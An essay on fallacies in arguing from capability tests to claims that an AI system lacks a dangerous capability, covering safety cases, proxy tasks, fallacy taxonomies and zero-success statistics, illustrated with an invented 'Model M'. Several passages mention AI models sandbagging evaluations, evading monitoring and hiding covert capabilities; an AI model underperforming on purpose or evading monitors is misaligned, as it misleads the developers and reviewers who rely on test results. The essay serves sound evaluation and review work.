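# Fallacies in arguing from capability tests to the claim that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability

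## Safety cases, capability tests and claims of incapability

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and several governments, test those systems for abilities that could enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. If a system does badly on the tests, its developer will often conclude that it lacks the ability and that this danger is therefore no reason to hold back a release. An incapability claim is a statement that a system lacks a given dangerous capability. Such a claim can be well founded, but it can also rest on a mistake in reasoning, sometimes one that engineers in older industries know from their own safety documents. To tell which, a reviewer has to examine the argument that leads from the test results to the claim. Safety engineering has a standard form for setting out such arguments.

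### The safety case

In a safety case, a developer sets out its evidence and reasoning for the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. "Assurance case" is the wider term, covering arguments about security and other properties as well as safety. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally shown that a product was safe by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to assess the safety of whole systems. Under the newer approach, the developer has to argue for an outcome, namely that the remaining risk is acceptable, and reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. The defence, aerospace and autonomous vehicle industries adopted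 the method later; *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds healthcare and high-rise building safety to the list.

Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They also cite critics who think safety cases give a false sense of assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and no easier to review. Most practitioners still consider the method effective.

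*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object; the paper's own example is that a model cannot perform some harmful capability. Evidence consists of artefacts that establish facts: test results, data and simulations. The argument is the rule that connects the two by stating why the evidence bears on the claim. People tend to leave the argument out because the connection looks obvious to whoever ran the tests.

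A safety case also needs a scope, the conditions under which its argument holds: who can use the system, through what interface, with which safeguards and for how long. In an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, anyone with a free online account can use the system, and the scope includes a buffer for one year of expected improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software that developers and users build around a model to give it tools, memory and a plan of work). Once improvements exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new case. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system is released.

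### How test results enter the argument

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm. It may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so that one can compare systems. It may be red-teaming, in which people or programs use open-ended methods to try to make the system show a dangerous behaviour. Or it may be a study in which volunteers attempt a realistic piece of work with the system's help and experts grade what they produce. Developers commonly combine these methods.

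Testing directly whether an AI system can help build a bioweapon would be reckless. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes a workflow that starts with an unacceptable outcome, identifies a strategy someone could use to cause it, and ends with a proxy task, a harmless task that stands in for the real one. If the outcome is that terrorists develop a bioweapon, the strategy might be to ask a chatbot for detailed instructions, and the proxy task might be to answer more than half of a set of questions on bioweapon development correctly. If the outcome is that an AI system steals another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained network), the strategy might be to break into the laboratory's servers, and the proxy task might be to find authentication flaws when given a list of relevant information.

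An inability argument is a safety case, or a branch of one, that rests on an incapability claim. In the version that Clymer and colleagues treat as standard, the developer must establish much more than a low score. A red team must have identified the strategies that users or the system itself could pursue if nothing restrained them, and it must be competitive with real attackers at finding them. Any system that cannot do the proxy tasks must also be unable to carry out those strategies. The system must fail the tasks even after developers have trained it to do them, and that training must reliably bring out what the system can do (the problem of elicitation). Finally, the system must remain incapable throughout deployment, while users build new scaffolding around it or train it further. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks.

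A developer can show that a system has a capability simply by demonstrating it. Showing that a system lacks one is harder, as Clymer and colleagues point out, because the system may have abilities that the testers' prompts did not bring out, and a more advanced system might underperform on purpose, a behaviour known as sandbagging.

Incapability claims usually affect release decisions through a company's safety framework, which is its standing policy on severe risks. Frameworks set capability thresholds and specify the extra protections a system needs once it crosses them. The claim that a model is below a threshold is therefore an incapability claim, and it immediately affects whether the model needs those protections. Buhl and colleagues add that a proper safety case must also justify the threshold and explain why a system below it is safe enough to deploy in the chosen way.

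### Model M and the four-step chain

In an invented example, the developer of an AI system called Model M claims that M cannot complete a multi-stage intrusion into a small company's network without expert help. The developer gave M five attempts at each of 20 cybersecurity tasks and counted no successes in the 100 attempts. Four red-teamers then worked with M for 40 hours and found no sign that it could do this. All runs used the same prompt format and computing budget.

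From here the reasoning usually goes as follows:

1. M failed these tasks.
2. So M cannot do tasks of this kind.
3. So M lacks the target capability, the real-world ability that the claim is about: a multi-stage intrusion without expert help.
4. So M cannot cause the harm that such intrusions do.

Only the first statement describes what happened, and even that depends on a scoring rule. If the rule gives no credit when M gains access to a machine and then stalls, "failed" includes runs that a security specialist would want to see separately.

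The claim that M "cannot do tasks of this kind" goes beyond the test results in two ways. It extends from the 20 tasks tested to a wider class of tasks that nobody has defined. It also extends from "did not" to "cannot", because M was tested with only one style of prompt and one compute budget, while the claim covers every other prompt and every larger budget.

The next step in the argument, called transfer, goes from results on proxy tasks to behaviour in deployment. An intruder into a real network has to find a way in, obtain passwords or other credentials, move from machine to machine and recover from dead ends, all in one continuous effort. Test tasks may isolate a single stage of that work. They may also be harder than breaking into a small company's network, which can have an unpatched server and an administrator who reuses passwords. Or M may fail them because of something real networks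 lack, such as an awkward tool interface. The score of 0 out of 100 is not evidence for or against transfer.

Even if M lacks the target capability, it may still help cause the harm in other ways. The claim about the capability included the words "without expert help", but some criminals are experts, and M might save them days of work. M might also write convincing fraudulent emails for an attack that people carry out by hand, or a user might connect it to tools that its developer never tried. The claim that M "cannot cause the harm" rules out all of these possibilities, although the developer didn't test any of them.

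The last statement also does not settle whether to deploy. In the illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. A hundred test runs alone cannot show that a probability is below that level. Most of the assurance would have to come from the rest of the argument: how far below the threshold M is, how many people would try, and what else they would need.

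### Inductive support, fallacies and defeaters

Each step goes beyond its evidence, but that is no objection to it. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true, because it contains nothing that is not already in them. The premises of an inductive argument, if true, only make the conclusion probable, and the argument is stronger the more probable they make it. Almost everything we know about the behaviour of machines rests on inductive arguments. Clymer and colleagues remark that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Nobody could prove this deductively, but hardly anybody doubts it, because GPT-2 falls so far short of every relevant task that no plausible change of prompt would close the gap. Clymer and colleagues call such a gap a margin of safety and advise developers to measure it by testing systems on easier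 versions of the dangerous task and on its component parts. The developer of Model M reported no such measurement.

The strength of an inductive argument depends on the exact claim. Suppose that M has the same chance of success on every attempt and that the attempts are independent. If that chance were one in ten, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be about 1 in 38,000. If it were one in 500, the probability would be about 82%. So 100 straight failures are strong evidence against a success rate of one in ten but very weak evidence against a rate of one in 500. The lower rate matters if an attacker can let M try a thousand times.

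One can always turn the chain into a valid deduction by adding premises. For example, Clymer and colleagues require that anything that fails the proxy tasks also be unable to carry out the strategies, so failure on the tasks entails inability. But the added premise needs support, which will again be empirical. This is hard to avoid with AI because developers discover what a large model can do after they have trained it, whereas engineers design an aircraft control system to a specification and can derive much of its behaviour from the design. Lee and colleagues conclude that safety arguments for AI rely less on deduction and more on induction and statistical inference.

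An informal fallacy is a recurrent error of reasoning that lies in an argument's content or support, not in its logical form. A formal fallacy, by contrast, can be spotted without knowing what the argument is about. "If M lacks the capability, M will fail the tasks; M failed the tasks; therefore M lacks the capability" is a formal fallacy when offered as a deduction, since M could have failed for other reasons. As an inductive argument, it may be strong or worthless, depending on how likely M would have been to fail if it did have the capability. A reviewer cannot judge that from the argument's form and has to know about the prompts, budget, tasks and people involved. For the same reason, reviewers can use the several lists of informal fallacies compiled by safety engineers to decide what to examine, but cannot apply them mechanically to reach a verdict.

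A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference in a safety case. If a user got M to break into a company's network unaided, that would be a defeater for the claim. A bug in the scoring script that recorded successes as failures would be a defeater for the evidence. If a different prompt format doubled M's score on similar tasks, the record of 100 failures would still be accurate, but one could no longer infer much from it. A fallacy is a flaw in the argument as written, whereas a defeater may be found months later and weaken an argument that was reasonable at the time, so an inductive case has to be kept up to date.

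In practice, defeaters often remove the support for a conclusion without showing that it is false. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the discussion of AI-assisted research and development in the February 2026 risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. One can accept that criticism in full and still believe that the risk was low. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra supplies another kind of possible defeater. It reports that the model could strategically underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI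 obtained that result largely by instructing the model to evade, so it does not show that Astra underperforms of its own accord. It does mean that, for a model of this class, a low score with nothing suspicious in the model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of inability than it used to be.

### Which incapability claims developers still make

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues rated arguments from dangerous-capability evaluations as practical and potentially strong, but weak in scalability. They reasoned that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities too. They expected developers to move on to control arguments, in which developers claim that safeguards prevent harm the system could otherwise cause. By late 2026 developers had made that shift for some capabilities but not others.

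The move away from claims of incapability has gone furthest in cybersecurity. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the next level, "Critical", for the still unreleased Astra. This withdrew a claim of incapability without asserting the capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) asserted it on 1 September. A model counts as Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploit development. Because those problems might have been in its training data, OpenAI also built a test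 set of 20 newer vulnerabilities. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the host machine. Capability is easier to prove than incapability because a few such demonstrations are enough.

Three weeks later, Anthropic was still making the harder argument, that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model on 22 September, treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel ones. MCNAIR, in an independent review of the public evidence on an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, explains that the CB-2 question is whether a model would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise that such a weapon demands. Anthropic argues largely by comparison that Opus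 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had disqualified the earlier model. The newer claim can therefore be no better founded than the older one. The card's wording on cyber is more guarded, with "no indication" that the model can develop novel offensive capabilities.

With the next release, Anthropic again placed its strongest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the CB-2 threshold, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the system card of November 2026. In one exercise, teams worked with the model on demanding biological projects, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet 13 of the 16 participants in one scenario thought they could not have finished in the allotted 16 hours without the model. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that Anthropic never stated which results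 would have changed it. The complaint is serious, because if no possible score would have counted against the claim, the actual scores did not support it either.

Anthropic's policy sets its AI research threshold at AI systems doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic says the model does not meet this threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told investors one day later, in a regulatory filing, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models, not what it has observed in current ones. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's course.

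When a developer can no longer claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the safety case relies on safeguards instead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users because of its cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. An argument based on safeguards can still depend on a claim of incapability as one of its premises. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, and the first of its eight numbered claims is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (abilities to act harmfully without being noticed). The first limitation listed in the same chapter is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

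## The catalogues of fallacies in safety arguments

Several later writers on safety cases have adopted a list of fallacies compiled by researchers at the University of Virginia and NASA's Langley Research Center. The researchers had studied failures of safety-critical systems, including an altitude warning system whose failure contributed to a major commercial aviation accident, and suspected that bad reasoning in safety arguments could make engineers overconfident. Greenwell, Holloway and Knight (2005) published an early version of the list as a technical report, *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. In 2006 they presented a reorganised version under the same title, with Jacob Pease, a graduate student in philosophy, as a fourth author.

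### Two reviewers and three safety cases

To find out whether fallacies were common, the group looked for publicly available safety arguments and found eight, in fields that included commuter rail and radioactive waste storage. They chose three that non-experts could follow. The first was an argument that European air traffic controllers could safely reduce the vertical distance between aircraft. The second was an argument that the Opalinus Clay, a clay formation in Switzerland, could hold radioactive waste safely for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study of how to argue that European airspace as a whole is safe. For the two airspace cases, the reviewers read only the main diagrams, which were nine pages and two pages long. The diagrams used Goal Structuring Notation, which places each claim in a box above the claims and evidence that support it.

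Two of the paper's authors read each case separately, marking any passage whose reasoning they thought was faulty and noting why. They then compared notes and agreed on which comments pointed to real fallacies. They took their names for the fallacies from T. E. Damer's textbook *Attacking Faulty Reasoning*. They judged only the arguments, not whether the airspace or the waste store was safe.

| Fallacy (Damer's name) | Vertical separation | Waste store | Whole airspace |
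|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallacious use of language | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Red herring | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Omission of key evidence | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hasty inductive generalization | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallacy of composition | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 2 | 14 |

"Using the wrong reasons" means supporting a claim with premises that have little or no bearing on it. The vertical separation case gave four premises for the claim that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one of them concerned validity. The other three were that various aspects of the training programme had been specified, which can also be true of a bad programme. The developer of Model M would make the same mistake if it argued that its testers had brought out M's best performance because they had followed a written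 plan for doing so.

The figure of 29 makes the vertical separation case look worse than it was. All but one of the 16 instances of "using the wrong reasons" concerned a single inference that the argument used repeatedly. Counting that inference once reduces the total to 15.

The reviewers agreed on very little. In the vertical separation case, reviewer A found 15 fallacies and reviewer B found 18, but they shared only 4 of the 29 distinct findings, all instances of "using the wrong reasons". This is partly because reviewer A marked the repeated inference a few times and then ignored it, while reviewer B marked it every time. But they also disagreed about other fallacies. Each found two ambiguous passages, for example, and all four were different. They agreed somewhat more on the whole-airspace case, where they shared 4 of the 14 findings. These included both instances of the fallacy of composition,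 in which the argument inferred that the whole airspace was safe because each region was, without considering what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a neighbouring region.

Both reviewers thought the waste store case was the most convincing of the three. Reviewer B found nothing wrong with it. Reviewer A marked three passages, but the two later agreed that one of these, which he had called arguing from ignorance, was sound. The other two problems were omissions. The argument included no evidence for its claim that uncertainties were treated conservatively. A panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse, and the argument left out any scenarios they had rejected and their reasons. Red-team reports on AI systems can have the same gap if they describe the attack strategies the team tried but leave out those it considered and dropped.

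Greenwell and colleagues took these results to support their hypothesis that fallacies are prevalent in safety arguments. The support is fairly weak. They had only three cases, which they had chosen for readability, and two were preliminary documents that the engineers might have improved later. The study does show that even a case that two critical readers found compelling can omit evidence it needs.

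### From five general lists to 33 fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues then surveyed five general lists of fallacies, by Damer, Curtis, Dowden, Pirie and Govier. The lists had between 32 and 107 entries each and 339 in total, many of them duplicates. Dowden's, the longest, is part of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The researchers removed whole classes of fallacy that they did not expect to find in a safety case, went through the rest one by one, and merged those that differed only slightly. This left between 15 and 28 entries from each list. The remaining entries overlapped heavily, and the researchers consolidated them into 33 fallacies in eight categories.

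The examples in the following table are invented and mostly concern Model M.

| Category | The error | Example from a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | The argument uses its own conclusion as a premise, or defines a key term so that the claim is trivially true | The developer defines "capable of intrusion" as "able to pass our 20 tasks" and concludes that M is not capable |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material distracts the reader from a weakly supported claim | A section on whether M can break into networks consists mostly of details about how the company protects M's weights |
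| Fallacious appeals | The argument relies on an irrelevant authority, concept or comparison | "Other companies use 20 tasks, so 20 tasks are enough" |
| Mathematical fallacies | The argument makes a mistake about probability or statistics | "M failed all 100 attempts, so its chance of success is 0.00%" |
| Unsupported assertions | The argument states a claim without evidence | "M is no more capable than its predecessor", with no comparison of the two |
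| Anecdotal arguments | The claim holds in some circumstances, but the argument does not show that it holds generally | "A security specialist spent an afternoon with M and got nowhere, so attackers will get nowhere" |
| Omission of key evidence | An otherwise complete argument lacks evidence that it needs | The developer reports no successes in 100 attempts, but not how often M gained access to a machine and then stalled |
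| Linguistic fallacies | Misleading wording leads the reader to an unwarranted conclusion | "M gives attackers no meaningful help", with no account of what would be meaningful |

### What the authors left out

Greenwell and colleagues assumed that safety arguments contain no wilful attempts at deception, so they removed fallacies they called malicious, such as attacking a straw man. This assumption has some merit even when a company with money at stake is arguing for the release of its own product, because a reviewer can read the claims in a safety case but usually can't tell why the writer made them. An argument that omits an unfavourable result has the same gap whether the writer forgot the result or hid it. Greenwell and colleagues also dropped wishful thinking, reasoning that nobody would openly argue in a safety case that a claim is true because they want it to be.

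If a reviewer suspects deception, a list of fallacies is the wrong tool, and access to the raw test results would help more. The assumption also covers only the people who write the argument. An AI system that underperforms on purpose could mislead an honest developer, whose reasoning might then contain no fallacy.

Greenwell and colleagues also left out formal fallacies. They thought these unlikely in safety cases because engineers can write purely deductive arguments in formal notation and have a computer check them. Their own tallies support this: in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon added up the findings from the three cases and noted that none of the seven kinds of fallacy found is strictly formal. The excluded fallacies include affirming the consequent, which is the error of treating M's failures as deductive proof that it lacks the capability. Leaving it out of the 33 does little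 harm, since developers usually offer such failures only as inductive support.

I would miss the causal fallacies more, if one may put it from a reviewer's side.

Greenwell and colleagues removed nearly all causal fallacies from their catalogue on the grounds that safety arguments rarely try to establish that one event caused another. An incapability claim, however, usually includes a causal explanation: the system failed because it lacks the skill, not because the tool interface was awkward or the time limit too short. A developer who never rules out the other causes has made a causal error. The nearest of the catalogue's 33 entries is "correlation implies causation", the only causal fallacy left in it.

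They also dropped "hasty inductive generalization", which means drawing a general conclusion from too little evidence. Although they had found four instances of it in the vertical separation case, they thought the definition so broad that it covered most of the other fallacies. The list instead has the narrower entries "insufficient sample size" and "unrepresentative sample". The distinction is useful for Model M. The developer can run more attempts if 100 are too few, but another thousand attempts at the same 20 tasks won't help if those tasks are all of one type.

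The authors did not apply this reasoning consistently. "Omission of key evidence" is just as broad, since an argument from an unrepresentative sample also lacks evidence it needs. But they kept it as both a category and an entry within that category, explaining that it has many special forms.

Greenwell and colleagues also left out "drawing the wrong conclusion", an omission that matters for AI. They had found three instances of this fallacy and gave no specific reason for omitting it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a very similar problem in an argument that an AI system is unable to scheme, that is, to pursue its own aims covertly. The first defeater on the reviewers' list is that the headline claim appears broader than the argument and evidence support. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments to cover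 the rest of it. "Drawing the wrong conclusion" describes this error more directly than any of the 33 names.

### Why they abandoned Damer's categories

Damer defines a fallacy as a violation of one of five criteria for a good argument, which Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) summarise in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. The argument must be well formed, and its premises must be relevant to the conclusion, acceptable to a reasonable person, together sufficient to support the conclusion, and able to answer foreseeable criticisms. Greenwell and colleagues first sorted their list of fallacies by relevance, acceptability and sufficiency, but abandoned this scheme because of three problems.

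One problem was that the categories did not match the types of argument that appear in safety cases. A reviewer checking a page of statistics, for example, could not tell from the word "acceptability" what to look for. Another was that reviewers had to know what kind of error an argument contained before they could find it on the list, so the list did not help them work out whether there was an error at all.

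Many fallacies still fit more than one category. Suppose a developer argues that because neither M nor a certain hacking tool can break into a network alone, M cannot do so with the tool. Damer would call this fallacy of composition a problem of acceptability, because the inference is faulty. But the developer could repair it by testing M with the tool, which makes it look like a problem of sufficiency. Greenwell and colleagues worried that such overlaps would lead to contradictory advice, because a writer should delete an irrelevant premise but add to an insufficient one.

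The 2006 version groups fallacies by the type of argument in which they occur, so that reviewers don't have to learn all 33 or suspect a mistake in advance. A reviewer who finds statistics in a safety case checks the mathematical fallacies, and one who finds a reference to an industry standard checks the fallacious appeals. The 2006 version describes the eight categories as largely orthogonal and troublesome overlaps as unlikely. That seems too optimistic for capability tests. If someone reports M's 100 failures and concludes that M is harmless, the argument may contain a mathematical fallacy, an anecdotal argument and an omission at once.

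Holloway, one of the four authors, later co-wrote a guide closer to Damer's approach, *A Primer on Argument Assessment* (Holloway and Wasson, 2021). The reviewer takes one step of an argument at a time and asks whether its premises are believable and relevant, whether the reasoning is acceptable, and whether the step gives the required level of confidence. These questions suit a reviewer who has already chosen a step to examine, while the eight categories are more useful for deciding which parts of an argument to examine.

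### Fallacies as one kind of defeater

In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) place logical fallacies within a much wider scheme of defeaters. They searched publications from 2004 to 2024 for assurance cases with recorded defeaters. Many papers contained parts of a case but no defeaters, and the search yielded six safety arguments from ten papers, including the team's own work on small drones. Two team members independently labelled each defeater and then worked out a common set of themes. The team acknowledges that the sample is small and that the categories sometimes overlap.

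Logical fallacies are one of their seven categories. The other six cover much that can go wrong with a claim about Model M even if nobody has reasoned badly:

- **Contextual defeaters** arise when operating conditions differ from those the developer assumed, as when a user connects M to an untested tool.
- **Evidence validity defeaters** undermine the data or the tests, as a faulty scoring script would.
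- **Requirements defeaters** concern requirements that are missing, wrong, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent. If nobody has defined "expert help", the claim that M cannot complete an intrusion without it is ambiguous.
- **Structural defeaters** lie in the design of the system, such as a single safeguard with no backup.
- **Adversarial defeaters** come from deliberate interference, for example by someone who trains M further to make it better at hacking.
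- **Uncertainty defeaters** include gaps in knowledge, random variation between test runs, and dangers that nobody has yet thought of.

Within the logical category, Gohar and colleagues list 18 sub-types, divided into relevance, acceptability and sufficiency. They credit the names and this division to the 2006 paper, but in that paper Greenwell and colleagues explained why they had abandoned the division. The 18 sub-types match those that Yuan and colleagues attribute to a 2005 version, which had the three categories, so Gohar and colleagues seem to have used the older list but cited the newer paper. The difference matters to anyone who consults "the Greenwell taxonomy", because "hasty inductive generalization" and "drawing the wrong conclusion" are on the list of 18 but not on the list of 33.

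Gohar and colleagues' examples also show how easily one fallacy can be mistaken for another. They describe the gambler's fallacy as the belief that past random events affect future ones. The usual example is a roulette player who thinks black is due after a run of red. Their example is someone who declares a drone safe because its last 100 flights had no problems. But this person need not believe that earlier flights influence later ones. They are drawing a conclusion about flights in general from a sample of 100, which looks much more like hasty generalisation.

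Like M's 100 failures, the 100 flights are good evidence against a high rate of problems but weak evidence against a low one. It is a mistake to infer "safe" from such a record without saying how rare problems have to be or whether future flights will take place in similar conditions.

The entry on hasty inductive generalization gives the example of a drone whose battery use on two one-minute flights supposedly shows that it can fly for eight minutes. The neighbouring entry, on arguing from ignorance, gives the example of a battery that must be healthy because it has never had a fault. The battery argument and the 100-flight argument both conclude that all is well from a record without trouble, yet they have different labels. Graydon observes that a single bad step of reasoning can plausibly fit the definitions of several informal fallacies. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy,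 researchers also disagree about how best to name, classify and even define fallacies.

The writer of a safety case therefore learns little from a label alone. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, linked to an existing taxonomy. The record states what the defeater is, who raised it, when and where it applies, why it matters, and how the developer has responded. For Model M, "hasty generalisation" would be a poor entry. A better one would record that all 100 attempts used the same prompt format, that this weakens the inference from "failed" to "cannot", and that the developer should reconsider the claim if another format raises M's score.

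### Where the four main errors belong

Four errors matter most for claims that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability. Hasty generalisation is drawing a conclusion about a whole class of tasks from too few tests, or from tests that are too similar. Proxy substitution is treating failure on a proxy task as failure on the real task, without showing that a system that fails the proxy must also fail the real task. Arguing from ignorance is treating a lack of evidence for a capability as evidence against it, without an adequate search. The fourth error is leaving out evidence that the argument needs, or ignoring evidence against the claim. These errors fit into the two lists as follows.

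| Error | Greenwell and colleagues, 2006 | Gohar and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty generalisation | Insufficient sample size; unrepresentative sample | Hasty inductive generalization |
| Proxy substitution | No entry; nearest are oversimplification, irrelevant premise and unjustified comparison | No entry; nearest are using the wrong reasons, faulty analogy and confusion of necessary and sufficient conditions |
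| Arguing from ignorance | Arguing from ignorance | Arguing from ignorance |
| Omission of evidence | Omission of key evidence; ignoring available counter-evidence | Omission of key evidence; ignoring the counter-evidence |

The closest match to proxy substitution in the 2006 list is oversimplification, in which an argument cites results from a model of a system's behaviour without showing that the model corresponds to the system. For instance, an engineer might simulate an aircraft's brakes and never check the simulation against real brakes. In a capability test, the developer tests the real AI system but simplifies the task. An argument that commits proxy substitution has much the same gap as one that oversimplifies, because it doesn't show that the simplified task behaves like the real one in the ways that matter.

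The fallacy of "using the wrong reasons" fits only the worst proxy tasks. If the developer of Model M had tested it on the history of computing, the results would have almost no bearing on whether it could break into a network. Most proxy tasks are more relevant. Finding a software flaw, for example, has some bearing on intrusion, but it is hard to say how much.

Faulty analogy is the assumption that two things alike in some respects must be alike in another. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a developer who reuses the safety argument for an earlier system without discussing how the new one differs, and suggest that such an analogy may have contributed to the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. They think the argument is more convincing if the developer adds a premise that the differences are minor. The developer of Model M would need a similar premise about the differences between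 its 20 tasks and a real intrusion, as well as evidence for that premise, which is harder to supply.

Confusing necessary and sufficient conditions most exactly describes the error in claims of incapability, though there the usual confusion is reversed. Gohar and colleagues describe people who mistake a necessary condition for a sufficient one, such as someone who thinks a drone is safe because it has a collision avoidance system. In a claim of incapability, the developer mistakes a sufficient condition for a necessary one. Suppose that any system able to discover new software flaws could break into a small company's network. Discovering flaws would then be enough to show the dangerous capability, but failing to discover them would not show that the system lacks it, because an intruder can also get in with a reused password. To infer inability from failure, the developer has to show that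 the real attack requires the skill that the proxy task measures.

An even closer match falls outside the 18 logical sub-types. Under evidence validity, Gohar and colleagues list defeaters that concern testing and validation. Their example is a maximum safe wind speed that engineers established without testing in turbulent winds. Like a proxy task, those tests may have been accurate and relevant but still omitted the conditions that make the real task different. A reviewer who consulted only the logical fallacies would not find this type of defeater.

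## Hasty generalisation from test results

The developer of Model M recorded 100 failures and concluded that M cannot do tasks of this kind. This is a hasty generalisation if the sample is so small that an ability M shows only occasionally would probably not appear in it. It is also hasty if the sample is unrepresentative, meaning that its tasks differ from others of their kind in ways that affect whether M succeeds.

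Leddy, writing in *Informal Logic*, treats the two faults as one. He argues that a sample that fully represents the population justifies the generalisation whatever its size, and that a small size is just one sign that a sample may be unrepresentative. This is right about uniform populations. A chemist can take a compound's melting point from one pure sample because every other pure sample melts at the same temperature. But people who test AI systems rarely know that their tasks are alike in this way, so they need enough trials to make an unrepresentative sample unlikely.

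*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives three conditions under which generalising from tests is sound. The sample must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from noise. The test inputs must represent those the system will receive in deployment. The result must also hold for items outside the test set, so that it reflects a lasting property of the system rather than a peculiarity of the test items.

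The conclusion must also stay within what the sample covers. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed four times in five at cybersecurity tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate assumes that the model has 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per task and that the tasks resemble AISI's own. The same data would give much weaker support to an estimate without those two conditions.

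### The upper bound after zero successes

Suppose that M has the same chance p of succeeding at every attempt, and that the outcome of one attempt tells us nothing about the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so n attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record has a probability of exactly 5%:

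(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 attempts this gives 2.95%. If M's true success rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty series of 100 attempts would contain no successes. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) gives the formula as the zero-success case of an exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934.

A shortcut known as the rule of three gives nearly the same answer, a bound of about 3/n. It works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Kaur credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound in 1983.

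| Trials, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 2,995 | 0.09997% | 0.1002% |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of M's success rate, which may well be zero. The 95% is not the probability that the rate is below 2.95%, because that probability also depends on what one believed about M before the test. Someone who began by regarding every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely could say that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 2.92%, which is almost the same figure. Someone who already had good reason to think M capable would need a higher figure.

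At a success rate of 2.95%, an attacker who let M try 1,000 times could expect about 30 successes. The developer needs 299 trials without a success to conclude that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to conclude that it is below 0.1%.

### How low the rate has to be

A developer cannot use statistics alone to decide which of these rates is low enough, because that depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and what happens when one fails. If failures have no consequences for the attacker, the chance of at least one success in N attempts at success rate p is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate would have to be under about one in 19,500, and the developer would need some 58,400 trials without a success to show that.

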